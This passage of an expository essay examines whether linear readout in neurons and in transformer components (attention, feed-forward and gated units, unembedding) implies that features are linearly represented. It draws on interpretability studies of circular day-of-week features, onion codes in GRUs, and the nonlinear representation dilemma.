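These are good reasons to use a simple decoder, but they don't always favour a linear one. A quadratic decoder with five inputs has 21 adjustable parameters, far fewer than the 10,001 in a linear decoder with 10,000 inputs. Ivanova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a decoder's complexity alongside its accuracy. One measure of complexity is the number of training examples a decoder needs to reach a given performance, which lets researchers compare very different kinds of decoder.

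They also suggest trying a range of decoders and assuming that downstream neurons are more likely to use information that simpler decoders can extract. That is a sensible starting assumption, but a neuron's wiring can make a simple function hard for it to compute and a complicated one easy.

If researchers defend linear decoders in this way, they can no longer conclude from a decoder's failure that the next neuron can't use the information. The failure means only that the information is absent or in another format, or that the data were too poor to reveal it.

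### Information relative to a reader

The remaining option is to stop asking whether information is explicit in general, and to state which readers could use it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a way to measure this. The researcher chooses a class V of allowed predictors. Each takes the recorded activity X and gives a probability for every possible value of the variable Y. Then

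usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the class can achieve without seeing the activity, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest that any can achieve when it sees the activity. Surprise is −log₂ of the probability the predictor assigns to the correct answer, so a predictor that is certain and right has a surprise of 0 bits.

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, usable information amounts to the variance that a linear regression explains. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation may carry a lot of information about a variable but very little usable information if the encoding is highly nonlinear.

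For two independent inputs that are each on half the time, the usable information about their XOR depends on the reader:

| Class of readers | Usable information |
|---|---|
| A weighted sum that an S-shaped curve turns into a probability | 0 bits |
| A weighted sum and threshold, with a fitted probability for each of the two outputs | 0.31 bits |
| A two-layer neuron that can compute XOR | 1 bit |

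The first two classes are linear in the ordinary sense, but the second does better on XOR because it can compute OR. When OR is false, XOR is also false, and when OR is true, XOR is true two times out of three. The claim that information is "not linearly decodable" is therefore incomplete without a description of how the decoder turns its sum into an answer.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original but is nearly useless to a reader who cannot break the code. Decrypting it creates usable information for that reader. Similarly, untangling makes object identity more usable to a linear reader.

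Xu and colleagues also show that the error in estimating usable information typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, and that more complex classes of readers need more samples for the same accuracy. A researcher can therefore include nonlinear readers and still judge how accurate the estimate is.

Pohl and colleagues go further and separate four properties that researchers often combine when they say that a brain area represents something. For a feature s, a response r and other features n:

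- **Sensitivity** is the share of the uncertainty about s that r removes, I(s; r) / H(s).
- **Specificity** is the share of the variation in r that s explains, I(s; r) / H(r).
- **Invariance** is high when, for a given value of s, r does not depend on n: 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s).
- **Functionality** means that later processing uses the information in r about s, which researchers can best test by intervening on r.

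Here H is uncertainty and I is the information that one quantity carries about another. These definitions do not involve a decoder, so we can also use them to describe what changes between the retina and IT. Sensitivity to object category cannot increase along the way, but specificity and invariance tend to increase.

Invariance still depends on the choice of decoder. IT activity as a whole also carries an object's size and position, so the population is not invariant to them, but a particular readout of it can be. Pohl and colleagues describe the same situation in V1, where individual neurons' responses change with contrast but a decoder can recover orientation regardless. They say further research is needed on how later areas read orientation from V1.

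Stating the class of decoders makes a decoding result clearer, but researchers still have to choose the class. For a claim about what the next neuron could extract, a reasonable choice would be two-layer neurons with few inputs per branch and mostly positive weights. Researchers would then have to specify how many inputs share a branch, how strongly the branches respond and which signals arrive together, but nobody has measured these properties in most brain areas.

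## How the parts of a transformer read the residual stream

Researchers can inspect how each component of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, reads its input, because every connection is a number in the model's files. Each component starts by multiplying a shared vector, the residual stream, by a matrix. Some researchers conclude from this that the information a model uses must be linearly accessible, meaning that a linear map can recover it from that vector. The readout-plausibility argument makes the same inference about neurons. The premise that the first step is linear is much more secure for transformers than for neurons, but in both cases nonlinear steps follow it.

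### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It represents each token by a vector h, a list of d numbers that changes from layer to layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The length d can range from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

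Each layer has two components. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of the word "bank", which means a riverbank if "water", "mud" and "fish" are nearby. The second component, the feed-forward block, processes each position separately. Both add their results to the stream:

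h′ = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + feed-forward(h′)

At any point, the stream is the token's initial vector plus everything earlier components have added. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into a score for every token the model could produce next.

### The argument from linear reading

The argument concerns features, which are properties of the text, such as whether it is a question or has a positive tone. It runs parallel to the one about neurons:

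1. A component can use a feature directly only if it can extract it from the stream in one step.
2. Every component begins with a linear map.
3. So the features a model uses are linearly accessible.

The second premise comes from Elhage and colleagues' 2021 paper, which describes every layer as reading from the residual stream through one linear map and writing to it through another. Because these maps are linear, they could trace connections between layers by multiplying one layer's write matrix by a later layer's read matrix. The product shows how much of the earlier layer's output the later layer reads.

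In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave linear accessibility as one of three reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions. A neuron in the next layer can select a feature that has its own direction, but with a nonlinear code the model "would not be able to do this in a single step". They accepted that a network could read nonlinear codes using several layers, but expected this to be inefficient.

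In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) make the stronger claim that transformers pass information through linear interfaces, and that any feature read through one must lie in a fixed linear subspace, whatever the surrounding text. If the interface computes w·h, only the part of h along w can affect the result, and w is the same for every text.

That proof is sound, but it applies only to features that a linear interface can decode, because Saurez and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a "communicable" feature. The interfaces they list are the unembedding and the part of attention that copies information between positions. They leave out the feed-forward block and the part of attention that chooses where to copy from, which are where a transformer could read a feature nonlinearly.

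Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that earlier work often ran together. Let zᵢ be the value of feature i in a text:

- **Linear representation:** the stream is a sum of feature directions, h = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ.
- **Linear accessibility:** for each feature there is a vector bᵢ such that bᵢ·h is close to zᵢ.

Representing features linearly does not guarantee that a linear readout can recover them accurately. If the residual stream h is the sum of feature directions aⱼ scaled by their values zⱼ, then reading it along bᵢ gives bᵢ·h = Σⱼ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ), so every other active feature whose direction overlaps with bᵢ disturbs the reading of feature i. The argument from linear reading concerns whether features are accessible to a linear readout.

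### What each component reads

An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head takes three readings at every position:

- **query:** q = W_Q h
- **key:** k = W_K h
- **value:** v = W_V h

The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones to determine how much of each position's value to copy. Every number in a query, key or value is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. The models in Elhage and colleagues' 2021 paper typically had 12 heads, 64 numbers per query and a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least 704 independent directions in the stream have no effect on a given head's queries.

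The feed-forward block starts by computing W₁h + b₁, where b₁ is a list of constants. This gives one weighted sum for each of the block's hidden units, of which there are typically four times as many as there are numbers in the stream. The unembedding computes a score for each token i, called a logit:

logitᵢ = uᵢ·h

where uᵢ is that token's row in the unembedding matrix.

The parts of a transformer read the residual stream linearly because engineers build the network that way, though normalisation is the one complication. Neuroscientists had to infer the corresponding claim about neurons from physiology.

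### Normalisation

Before a component reads the stream, the model rescales the vector to keep its size under control. A common method, RMSNorm, divides h by

r(h) = √( (h₁² + … + h_d²) / d )

and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The older layer normalisation also subtracts the average of the entries and adds learned constants. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2021 that all of this except the division can be merged into the matrix that comes next. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, take the same approach and treat the division as a rescaling of each component's contribution.

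The division is the same for every reading at a given position. Vompa (2026) points out in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that it scales a feature's signal and the interference from other features by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The division also never changes the sign of a weighted sum.

With any other threshold, the division does matter, because r(h) depends on h. It can even make XOR linearly separable. Suppose the stream has only three numbers, (2x₁, 2x₂, 1), where x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. A reader gives them weights of −1, −1 and −2 after the model has divided the vector by its length, which differs from r(h) only by a constant factor:

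| x₁ | x₂ | Stream | Length | Weighted sum after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | (2, 0, 1) | 2.24 | −1.79 |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 2, 1) | 2.24 | −1.79 |
| 1 | 1 | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | −2 |

A threshold of −1.9 gives XOR. Without the division, the sums would be −2, −4, −4 and −6, and no threshold would work. The method depends on two features making up most of the vector's length. In a stream of thousands of numbers that carries many features at once, two features will usually change the length very little, so it is reasonable to treat the first step as approximately linear.

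### Attention multiplies two readings

The next step in an attention head is to compute a score for each pair of positions. If h is the vector at the current position and h* is the vector at an earlier one, the score is

score = (W_Q h)·(W_K h*) / √(length of the query)

Each term in this product multiplies a weighted sum of the entries of h by a weighted sum of the entries of h*. The score is linear in either vector if the other stays fixed, but not in both together. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, each proportional to e raised to its score.

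To see what the multiplication adds, suppose the query is a single number a and the key at an earlier position is a single number b, each either 1 or −1. The score is ab, which is 1 if they match and −1 if they differ. Suppose also that the value at the earlier position is 1, and that the only other position the head can attend to has a score of 0 and a value of 0. Softmax gives the earlier position a weight of e/(e + 1), or 0.73, if a and b match, and 0.27 if they differ, so the head adds 0.73 or 0.27 to the stream. A later component can detect whether a and b match by comparing this number with ½, although no weighted sum of a and b could do this.

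Trained models use attention to test for matches. In small transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. An earlier head adds information about each token's predecessor to the residual stream, and the induction head's keys include this information. The attention score is therefore high where the predecessor is the same as the current token. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, so they were not relying on familiar word pairs.

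Once softmax has fixed the attention weights, the head's output is a weighted sum of values, each linear in the residual stream. Saurez and colleagues' argument applies to this copying step, but not to the computation of the weights, which determine where the head copies from.

### A plain feed-forward block computes XOR

The full formula for a standard feed-forward block is

feed-forward(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

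where σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each hidden unit separately. The original transformer used ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

A single ReLU unit cannot compute XOR. Its output never falls as its weighted sum rises, so comparing the output with a threshold is just another linear readout, as it was for a point neuron with a squashing function. But two units are enough, if one reads x₁ − x₂, the other reads x₂ − x₁, and the block adds their outputs:

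| x₁ | x₂ | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training can find this kind of solution. In the same 2022 paper that set out the single-step argument, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of six units to compute a nonlinear function of its features, the absolute values of three inputs. For each input x, the network learned one unit that computes ReLU(x) and another that computes ReLU(−x), and added their outputs. Replacing x with x₁ − x₂ gives the XOR circuit in the table. They also trained networks with 100 inputs and only 40 hidden units, which computed approximate absolute values for more inputs than they had units when most inputs were zero most of the time.

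Parity of ten inputs needs only ten ReLU units. If s is the number of inputs that are on, the output

ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − … − 2·ReLU(s − 9)

is 1 when s is odd and 0 when it is even, because each new term reverses the slope. All ten units read the same weighted sum, s, and differ only in their thresholds.

### The feed-forward block and the two-layer neuron

The resemblance to a neuron with nonlinear dendrites is clearest along a single output direction. Let u be a direction in the stream that some later component reads. The block's contribution along u is

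Σⱼ aⱼ σ( wⱼ·h + bⱼ ) + a constant

where wⱼ contains hidden unit j's input weights and aⱼ is the strength of that unit's effect along u. This is the formula for the two-layer neuron, with hidden units in place of branches and no final nonlinearity g.

However, a dendritic branch receives only the inputs that synapse on it, while every hidden unit in a transformer receives the whole stream. If the stream has 768 numbers and there are four times as many hidden units, W₁ has about 2.4 million weights, while a typical pyramidal cell has around 10,000 synapses.

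The signs of the weights also differ. In the XOR circuit above, x₁ excites one hidden unit and inhibits the other, which a biological neuron could not do without an extra inhibitory cell. The hand-built cell for ten-input parity also had ten branches, but it needed a separate input for each feature to signal that the feature was off. The transformer doesn't need these extra inputs, because its hidden units can have negative effects on the output.

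Dendrites are more capable than hidden units in other respects. A dendritic branch's response can depend on the timing of its inputs and their order along the branch, whereas a hidden unit has no memory and responds only to a weighted sum of its inputs.

### One gated unit is enough

Many newer models use a gated feed-forward block. Barez and colleagues mention a version called SwiGLU, which is part of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. Each hidden unit takes two weighted sums of the stream, a and b, and outputs

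SiLU(a)·b, where SiLU(a) = a / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Suppose a is 1 if the first feature is on and −1 if it is off, and b does the same for the second feature:

| a | b | SiLU(a) | SiLU(a)·b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.731 | −0.731 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.269 | −0.269 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.269 | 0.269 |

The gated hidden unit's output is negative when exactly one feature is on and positive otherwise, so its sign gives the parity of the two inputs. No single weighted sum and threshold can compute parity. Treating each hidden unit as a linear readout is therefore wrong for gated models, even if it is right for plain ones.

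A second unit that reads −a and −b makes the result exact. The two outputs add up to ab for any a and b, because SiLU(a) − SiLU(−a) = a. A gated block can therefore add up products of weighted sums, much as Pagan and colleagues' quadratic decoder does, using two hidden units per product.

### The unembedding

After the last layer, no hidden units remain between the residual stream and the logits. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a critical note on claims about linearity in transformers, accepts that the model's predictions have a simple linear form at this point. Information that affects the choice of the next token must already be in a form that the unembedding can read.

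Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that two influential theoretical explanations of linear features assume that the unembedding reads the vector directly. These explanations therefore apply only to the last layer, although other researchers often cite them to justify linear methods in the middle of a model.

The unembedding also uses little of what the stream contains. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) found that in 18 models, the part of the stream most closely tied to the next token had fewer than 20 effective dimensions out of thousands when the prompt had a simple one-token answer. Disturbing the rest of the stream still disrupted the models' output, so later computation depends on information that the unembedding barely reads.

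Even here, a nonlinear step follows. The model compares the logits, and the comparison can separate cases that no single logit can. Let s = x₁ + x₂, and suppose three tokens have these logits:

| Token | Logit | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "none" | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| "one" | s − ½ | −0.5 | **0.5** | 1.5 |
| "both" | 2s − 2 | −2 | 0 | **2** |

The token "one" has the highest logit only when exactly one input is on, so choosing the top token computes XOR from three linear readings. Hung and colleagues' decoder for object identity also ended by choosing the highest-scoring option, but in a language model this step is built in.

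### What counts as one reader

Whether a transformer can read XOR in one step depends on which part of it counts as the reader:

| Reader | What it does with the stream | Can it extract XOR? |
|---|---|---|
| One row of a reading matrix | Computes a weighted sum | No |
| One ReLU unit | Computes a weighted sum and cuts off negative values | No |
| One gated unit | Multiplies one weighted sum by a function of another | Yes |
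| One attention head | Multiplies readings from two positions | Yes |
| One feed-forward block | Adds up the outputs of many hidden units | Yes |

The table omits the small effect of normalisation. Its first two rows support the 2022 argument, which was about a neuron in the next layer. Garg and colleagues also treat such neurons as linear probes, and prove that adding a threshold and an activation function to a probe does not significantly increase the number of features a model can store.

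Linear readers can need many more dimensions than nonlinear ones. Suppose a model has m possible features, of which at most k are active at once. Garg and colleagues show that a stream with roughly k·log(m/k) dimensions is enough if the decoder can be nonlinear. A linear decoder that has to work for every combination of active features needs a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of k. Vompa shows that about k·log m dimensions are enough for a linear decoder if the feature directions are chosen at random and the decoder only has to succeed with high probability on a given combination. He adds that several transformer layers together can decode nonlinearly, so a model could store features too densely for a linear reader to recover.

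A single row or ReLU unit is a poor test of what the model can use, because the next component receives the output of the whole feed-forward block, which can turn XOR into an ordinary direction in the stream. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes the general objection that a function which starts with a linear map is "no more linear for it". Any function of the stream can be written this way, since multiplying by the identity matrix leaves the stream unchanged. The initial linear map restricts what a component can use only if it discards information, as the map to a head's 64-number query does.

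Researchers agree on the operations a transformer performs but can still disagree about whether one step means a matrix multiplication, a hidden unit or a whole block. The same problem arises with neurons, where the reader could be a dendritic branch or the whole cell, but that dispute is also partly about what the cell can do.

If the block is the reader, a linear code still takes fewer hidden units to read. One ReLU unit can respond to a feature that has its own direction, while computing XOR from x₁ and x₂ takes two. A model with a limited number of hidden units may therefore learn to store features linearly when several later components use them, even though its architecture does not require this.

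## Whether linear reading makes a model's features linear

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models store features as directions. Barez and colleagues list it first among the core hypotheses of research on models' internal workings. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them new that year. Many of those papers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method without testing it. If the argument from linear reading were sound, they would not need to test it, because the hypothesis would follow from the architecture.

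### The strong and weak versions

Lee and colleagues distinguish two versions of the hypothesis:

- **Strong:** all the features a network uses are linear directions.
- **Weak:** some of them are.

The argument from linear reading leads to the strong version, that all features are linear, because it applies to every feature a component uses. One well-documented exception is enough to refute that version. The weak version, that some features are linear, has plenty of support. For example, linear decoders have recovered the sentiment of film reviews and the latitude and longitude of places from language models. But almost no evidence could count against the weak version, because it allows other features to be nonlinear.

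Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing narrower claims, each about one feature at one point in one model on one dataset. They also distinguish whether a linear map can recover the feature from whether the model's later computation uses it, since researchers often merge the two questions.

Whether a linear decoder succeeds can depend on which feature researchers choose to decode. In a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, linear decoders distinguished black stones from white ones only 62–75% of the time, but distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's 99% of the time. A stone is white if it belongs to the current player on white's turn or to the opponent on black's turn, so its colour is the XOR of whose stone it is and whose turn it is. The researchers got the first result because they tried to decode a nonlinear function of features that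 a linear decoder could have read, though the result had looked like evidence of a nonlinear code.

Some facts never take a linear form even though the model can reproduce them. A single linear map can turn a model's vector for a country into its vector for the capital, but no such map works well for companies and their chief executives. According to one study that Lee and colleagues review, linear maps tend to work when the two names often occur together in the training data. Both kinds of fact pass through the same reading matrices, so the difference cannot come from the architecture.

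### A theorem and a test on modular division

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* states a theorem that a feature read through a linear interface lies in a fixed linear subspace. The theorem assumes that such an interface can decode the feature. It also assumes that each layer adds its output to the residual stream, that the same weights apply at every position, and that the feature takes the same value in at least two different texts. Saurez and colleagues add that a feature with K linearly separable values needs at most K − 1 dimensions, so a yes-or-no feature needs only one.

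To test whether the output head affects how a model encodes information, they trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network as its output head instead of a linear unembedding. In division modulo 97, 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 97. They also trained a linear decoder on the same internal vectors, without letting it influence the transformer.

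The nonlinear head reached about 95% accuracy on new problems and the linear decoder only about 20%, compared with about 1% for guessing. In some runs, however, the network developed Fourier structure, meaning it arranged numbers around a circle, and the linear decoder also succeeded in those runs and only those.

A circle suits a linear reader because of a trigonometric identity. Suppose the stream contains cos θ and sin θ, where θ is the angle of the correct answer, and each candidate answer n has its own angle θₙ. The reader can score each candidate with

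cos θₙ · cos θ + sin θₙ · sin θ = cos(θ − θₙ)

This is a weighted sum of two numbers in the stream, and it is highest for the correct answer.

The experiment is good evidence that a nonlinear reader allows a network to learn a code that a linear reader can barely use. The corresponding claim about linear readers needs no experiment, because if a linear head gets 95% of the answers right, a linear decoder can too. Saurez and colleagues do not report how many runs produced each kind of code, so it is unclear how strongly training favours one over the other.

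The result weakens their broader conclusion for the middle layers of a language model. The next feed-forward block to read a middle-layer vector is a small nonlinear network, much like the head in the experiment, so middle layers could hold features that a linear decoder misses. A feature may also have many readers, some of them linear, which would favour a linear code. The experiment had only one reader, so it cannot show how training resolves a conflict between linear and nonlinear readers.

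Lee and colleagues report that studies usually find linear decoding and steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its internal vectors) work best in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, both worked best at layer 15. If linear readers were the main cause of linear features, the clearest examples should instead be in the last layer, where the unembedding reads the stream. Lee and colleagues list the reason the middle layers work best as an open problem.

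### Features that are stored linearly but not read linearly

Even a model that builds its stream by adding up feature directions may need a nonlinear reader. Suppose the stream is a single number, h = z₁ + 2z₂, where each feature is 0 or 1. Both features are linearly represented, and their four combinations give h the values 0, 1, 2 and 3.

A threshold of 1½ recovers z₂. But z₁ is on when h is 1 or 3 and off when it is 0 or 2, so no threshold recovers it. A feed-forward block with three ReLU units can, by computing

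ReLU(h) − 2·ReLU(h − 1) + 2·ReLU(h − 2)

which gives 0, 1, 0 and 1. In the terms that Garg and colleagues use, z₁ has a linear representation but not linear accessibility.

Garg and colleagues also show that a feature's direction can mean either the direction used to write it or the direction used to read it, and that these can differ. Suppose a model adds (1, 0) to the stream for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy". Reading along (1, −1) recovers "cat" exactly, because it gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". They prove that the writing and reading directions can be almost at right angles in a large model, unless the lengths of the vectors are limited.

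The main result is that a linear reader needs more dimensions than a nonlinear one. With m possible features and at most k active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough for a nonlinear reader. If a linear reader must recover every feature's value, which lies between −1 and 1, to within a fixed error ε, a number proportional to k²·log m is enough, and at least a number proportional to (k²/log k)·log(m/k) is necessary.

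The k² comes from interference between overlapping features. If each active feature's overlap with the reading direction is below ε/k, the total error stays below ε even in the worst case. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow with (k/ε)².

The proof shows that 4k²·ln(m)/ε² dimensions are enough for random directions, where ln is the natural logarithm. An error below ½ is enough to tell whether an on-or-off feature is on. At that error, the formula gives about 22,000 dimensions for a million features with ten active at once, over five times the 4,000 or so that Saurez and colleagues treat as typical. With four active at once, it gives about 3,500.

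The other bounds have constants that Garg and colleagues leave unspecified, so only their growth is meaningful. With a million features, doubling the number active from 10 to 20 has this effect:

| Bound | Formula | k = 10 | k = 20 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for a nonlinear reader | k·ln(m/k) | 115 | 216 | 1.9 times |
| Necessary for a linear reader | (k²/ln k)·ln(m/k) | 500 | 1,445 | 2.9 times |
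| Enough for a linear reader | k²·ln m | 1,382 | 5,526 | 4 times |

A linear reader therefore needs relatively few dimensions when few features are active at once, but many more as that number grows. These are worst-case bounds, and a model could use fewer dimensions if occasional errors are acceptable. Having limited dimensions doesn't necessarily force a small model to use nonlinear codes, but it makes them more useful.

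### Codes that use magnitude

Some small recurrent networks are a clear counterexample to the strong hypothesis. Recurrent networks process one token at a time and carry a single vector forward. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks called GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. All of them learned the task, although the two smallest made a few mistakes.

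Csordás and colleagues then tried to change a stored sequence by editing the vector, using three ideas of how the network stores tokens. The table gives the share of cases in which the network then produced the intended sequence:

| What the edit replaced | 48 numbers in the vector | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
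| A linear subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| A token at the magnitude for its position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In the smallest networks, only the edit based on magnitude changed the output as intended. These networks store tokens from different positions in the same directions but at different scales, much as z₁ and z₂ share one number in the example above. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, because every direction passes through several layers, each holding the token from a different position. The edit's success shows that the networks' later steps use this code.

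This is direct evidence against inferring linear features from linear reading. The gates and output layer of a GRU also start by taking weighted sums of the vector, but the smallest networks still learned a nonlinear code. The larger networks had room for separate subspaces and used them, which is consistent with the capacity argument, although edits based on magnitude also worked on these networks.

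The result may not apply to large language models, which have far more dimensions. A GRU also reads the same vector at every step, so it can decode a layered code gradually. A transformer would have to do this across several layers.

### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known counterexample in language models, a circular feature, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They looked for features that need more than one dimension and do not split into simpler features that are independent or never occur together. To find them, they used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a few directions at a time, and grouped similar directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found groups in which the days of the week and the months of the year form circles in calendar order.

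To see whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. In early layers of both models, the researchers moved the vector to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. This changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole vector from a prompt about the other day. Later components therefore read the day from this part of the stream.

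GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, but it correctly answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days and 10 of the 144 about months, about as many as guessing would give. So a circle alone is not evidence that a model can calculate with it.

The circles show that not every feature has a single direction, but they can still be read linearly. Engels and colleagues note that the features they found are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, a weighted sum of the two coordinates can give 1 for Monday, about 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and less for the other days. A threshold of 0.8 then picks out Monday.

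### What later layers do with the circle

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers these questions by ordinary addition rather than by rotating around the circle. Asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of its internal vector from questions about months into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never answered with a month.

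Most of the addition step takes place in 28 hidden units of the feed-forward block at layer 18, about 0.2% of the block's units. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others reduced it only to 86%.

The model represents each sum n with several circles, each given by cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), where T is 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Linear decoders can recover these coordinates. But adding numbers in this form takes multiplication, because

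cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

Llama's gated hidden units can compute the products. In the calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 units take one number through the gate and the other through the second weighted sum, then multiply the results.

The two units with a period of 2 respond to parity. One fires when the model adds an even number and an odd one, and the other fires only when both numbers are even. The parity of a sum is the XOR of the two numbers' parities, so these units compute something that a linear readout of those parities could not. When Feucht and colleagues switched off both units, the model put more probability on neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

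This is strong evidence that one trained model combines linear readings nonlinearly to get information it needs. But Feucht and colleagues studied only that model, and they had to amplify the number features tenfold to change its answers reliably.

Engels and colleagues had also suggested that the circle of days represents time continuously, because adding "very late" to a prompt moved a day towards the next one. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Clock times moved a day by at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved a day about as much as clock times did.

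They then gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the vector for "Wednesday" halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model apparently keeps the time of day in a separate, roughly linear direction.

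Gupta and colleagues also moved the vector around the circle at a steady speed in an early layer. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Later layers therefore treat a range of positions as the same day, which is a nonlinear way to read a circle. Part of this pattern came from the model's scores for the names of the days, but a weaker version remained when Gupta and colleagues excluded those words. Days of the week are discrete, so the result may not apply to continuous features such as colour.

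A survey by Lee and colleagues lists several more counterexamples. Numbers form a spiral in three language models during two-digit addition, and the chemical elements form one in Llama 3 70B. Feucht and colleagues say that the earlier work on numbers did not show how models use such shapes in computation. Their own study shows how Llama 3.1 8B uses them. Lee and colleagues give no evidence that Llama 3 70B uses the spiral of elements. They also list nonlinear codes for handwritten digits in an image model and for the word "an" in GPT-2 Large, again without evidence that later components use them.

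### Why any nonlinear map is too many

If some features are nonlinear, an obvious response is to search for features with nonlinear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that this makes a common test meaningless unless researchers limit the map. The test checks whether a network follows a proposed algorithm:

1. Choose a variable in the algorithm and a map that is supposed to locate it in the network's internal vector.
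2. Run the network on two inputs, and copy the part of the vector that holds the variable from one run into the other.
3. Check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Feucht and colleagues used a linear version of this test, as did Csordás and colleagues for the first two rows of their table. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, some map passes the test perfectly for any network and any algorithm, under five assumptions:

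- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some vector that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

If a vector still identifies the input, the map itself can compute the algorithm's variable from that vector. After the swap, the map can produce a vector that makes the rest of the network give the required answer. The map then performs the computation that researchers using the test would attribute to the network.

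Experiments showed the same problem even when the last assumption was false. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the person who is not giving. With a flexible nonlinear map, language models with random weights passed the test 100% of the time, although they could not do the task. The map must have supplied the algorithm, because the models were untrained.

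The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and training may not find it. On a simpler task, one algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the nonlinear map being too small. The theorem also does not guarantee that a map will work on new inputs, but the maps for untrained models worked on examples that were not used to train them.

Linear maps better distinguished trained models from untrained ones. In a 410-million-parameter model, their scores were close to perfect only after training, and rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Simple nonlinear maps also improved during training, while the most complex one scored almost perfectly from the start.

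The map needs some limit, as decoders in neuroscience do, but it doesn't have to be linear. The edit that worked on small GRUs used a specific nonlinear code, with one vector per token, scaled by a simple function of position. For a transformer, researchers could limit the map to what one attention head or feed-forward block of the size used in the model can compute, then check that the map fails on the same network with random weights.
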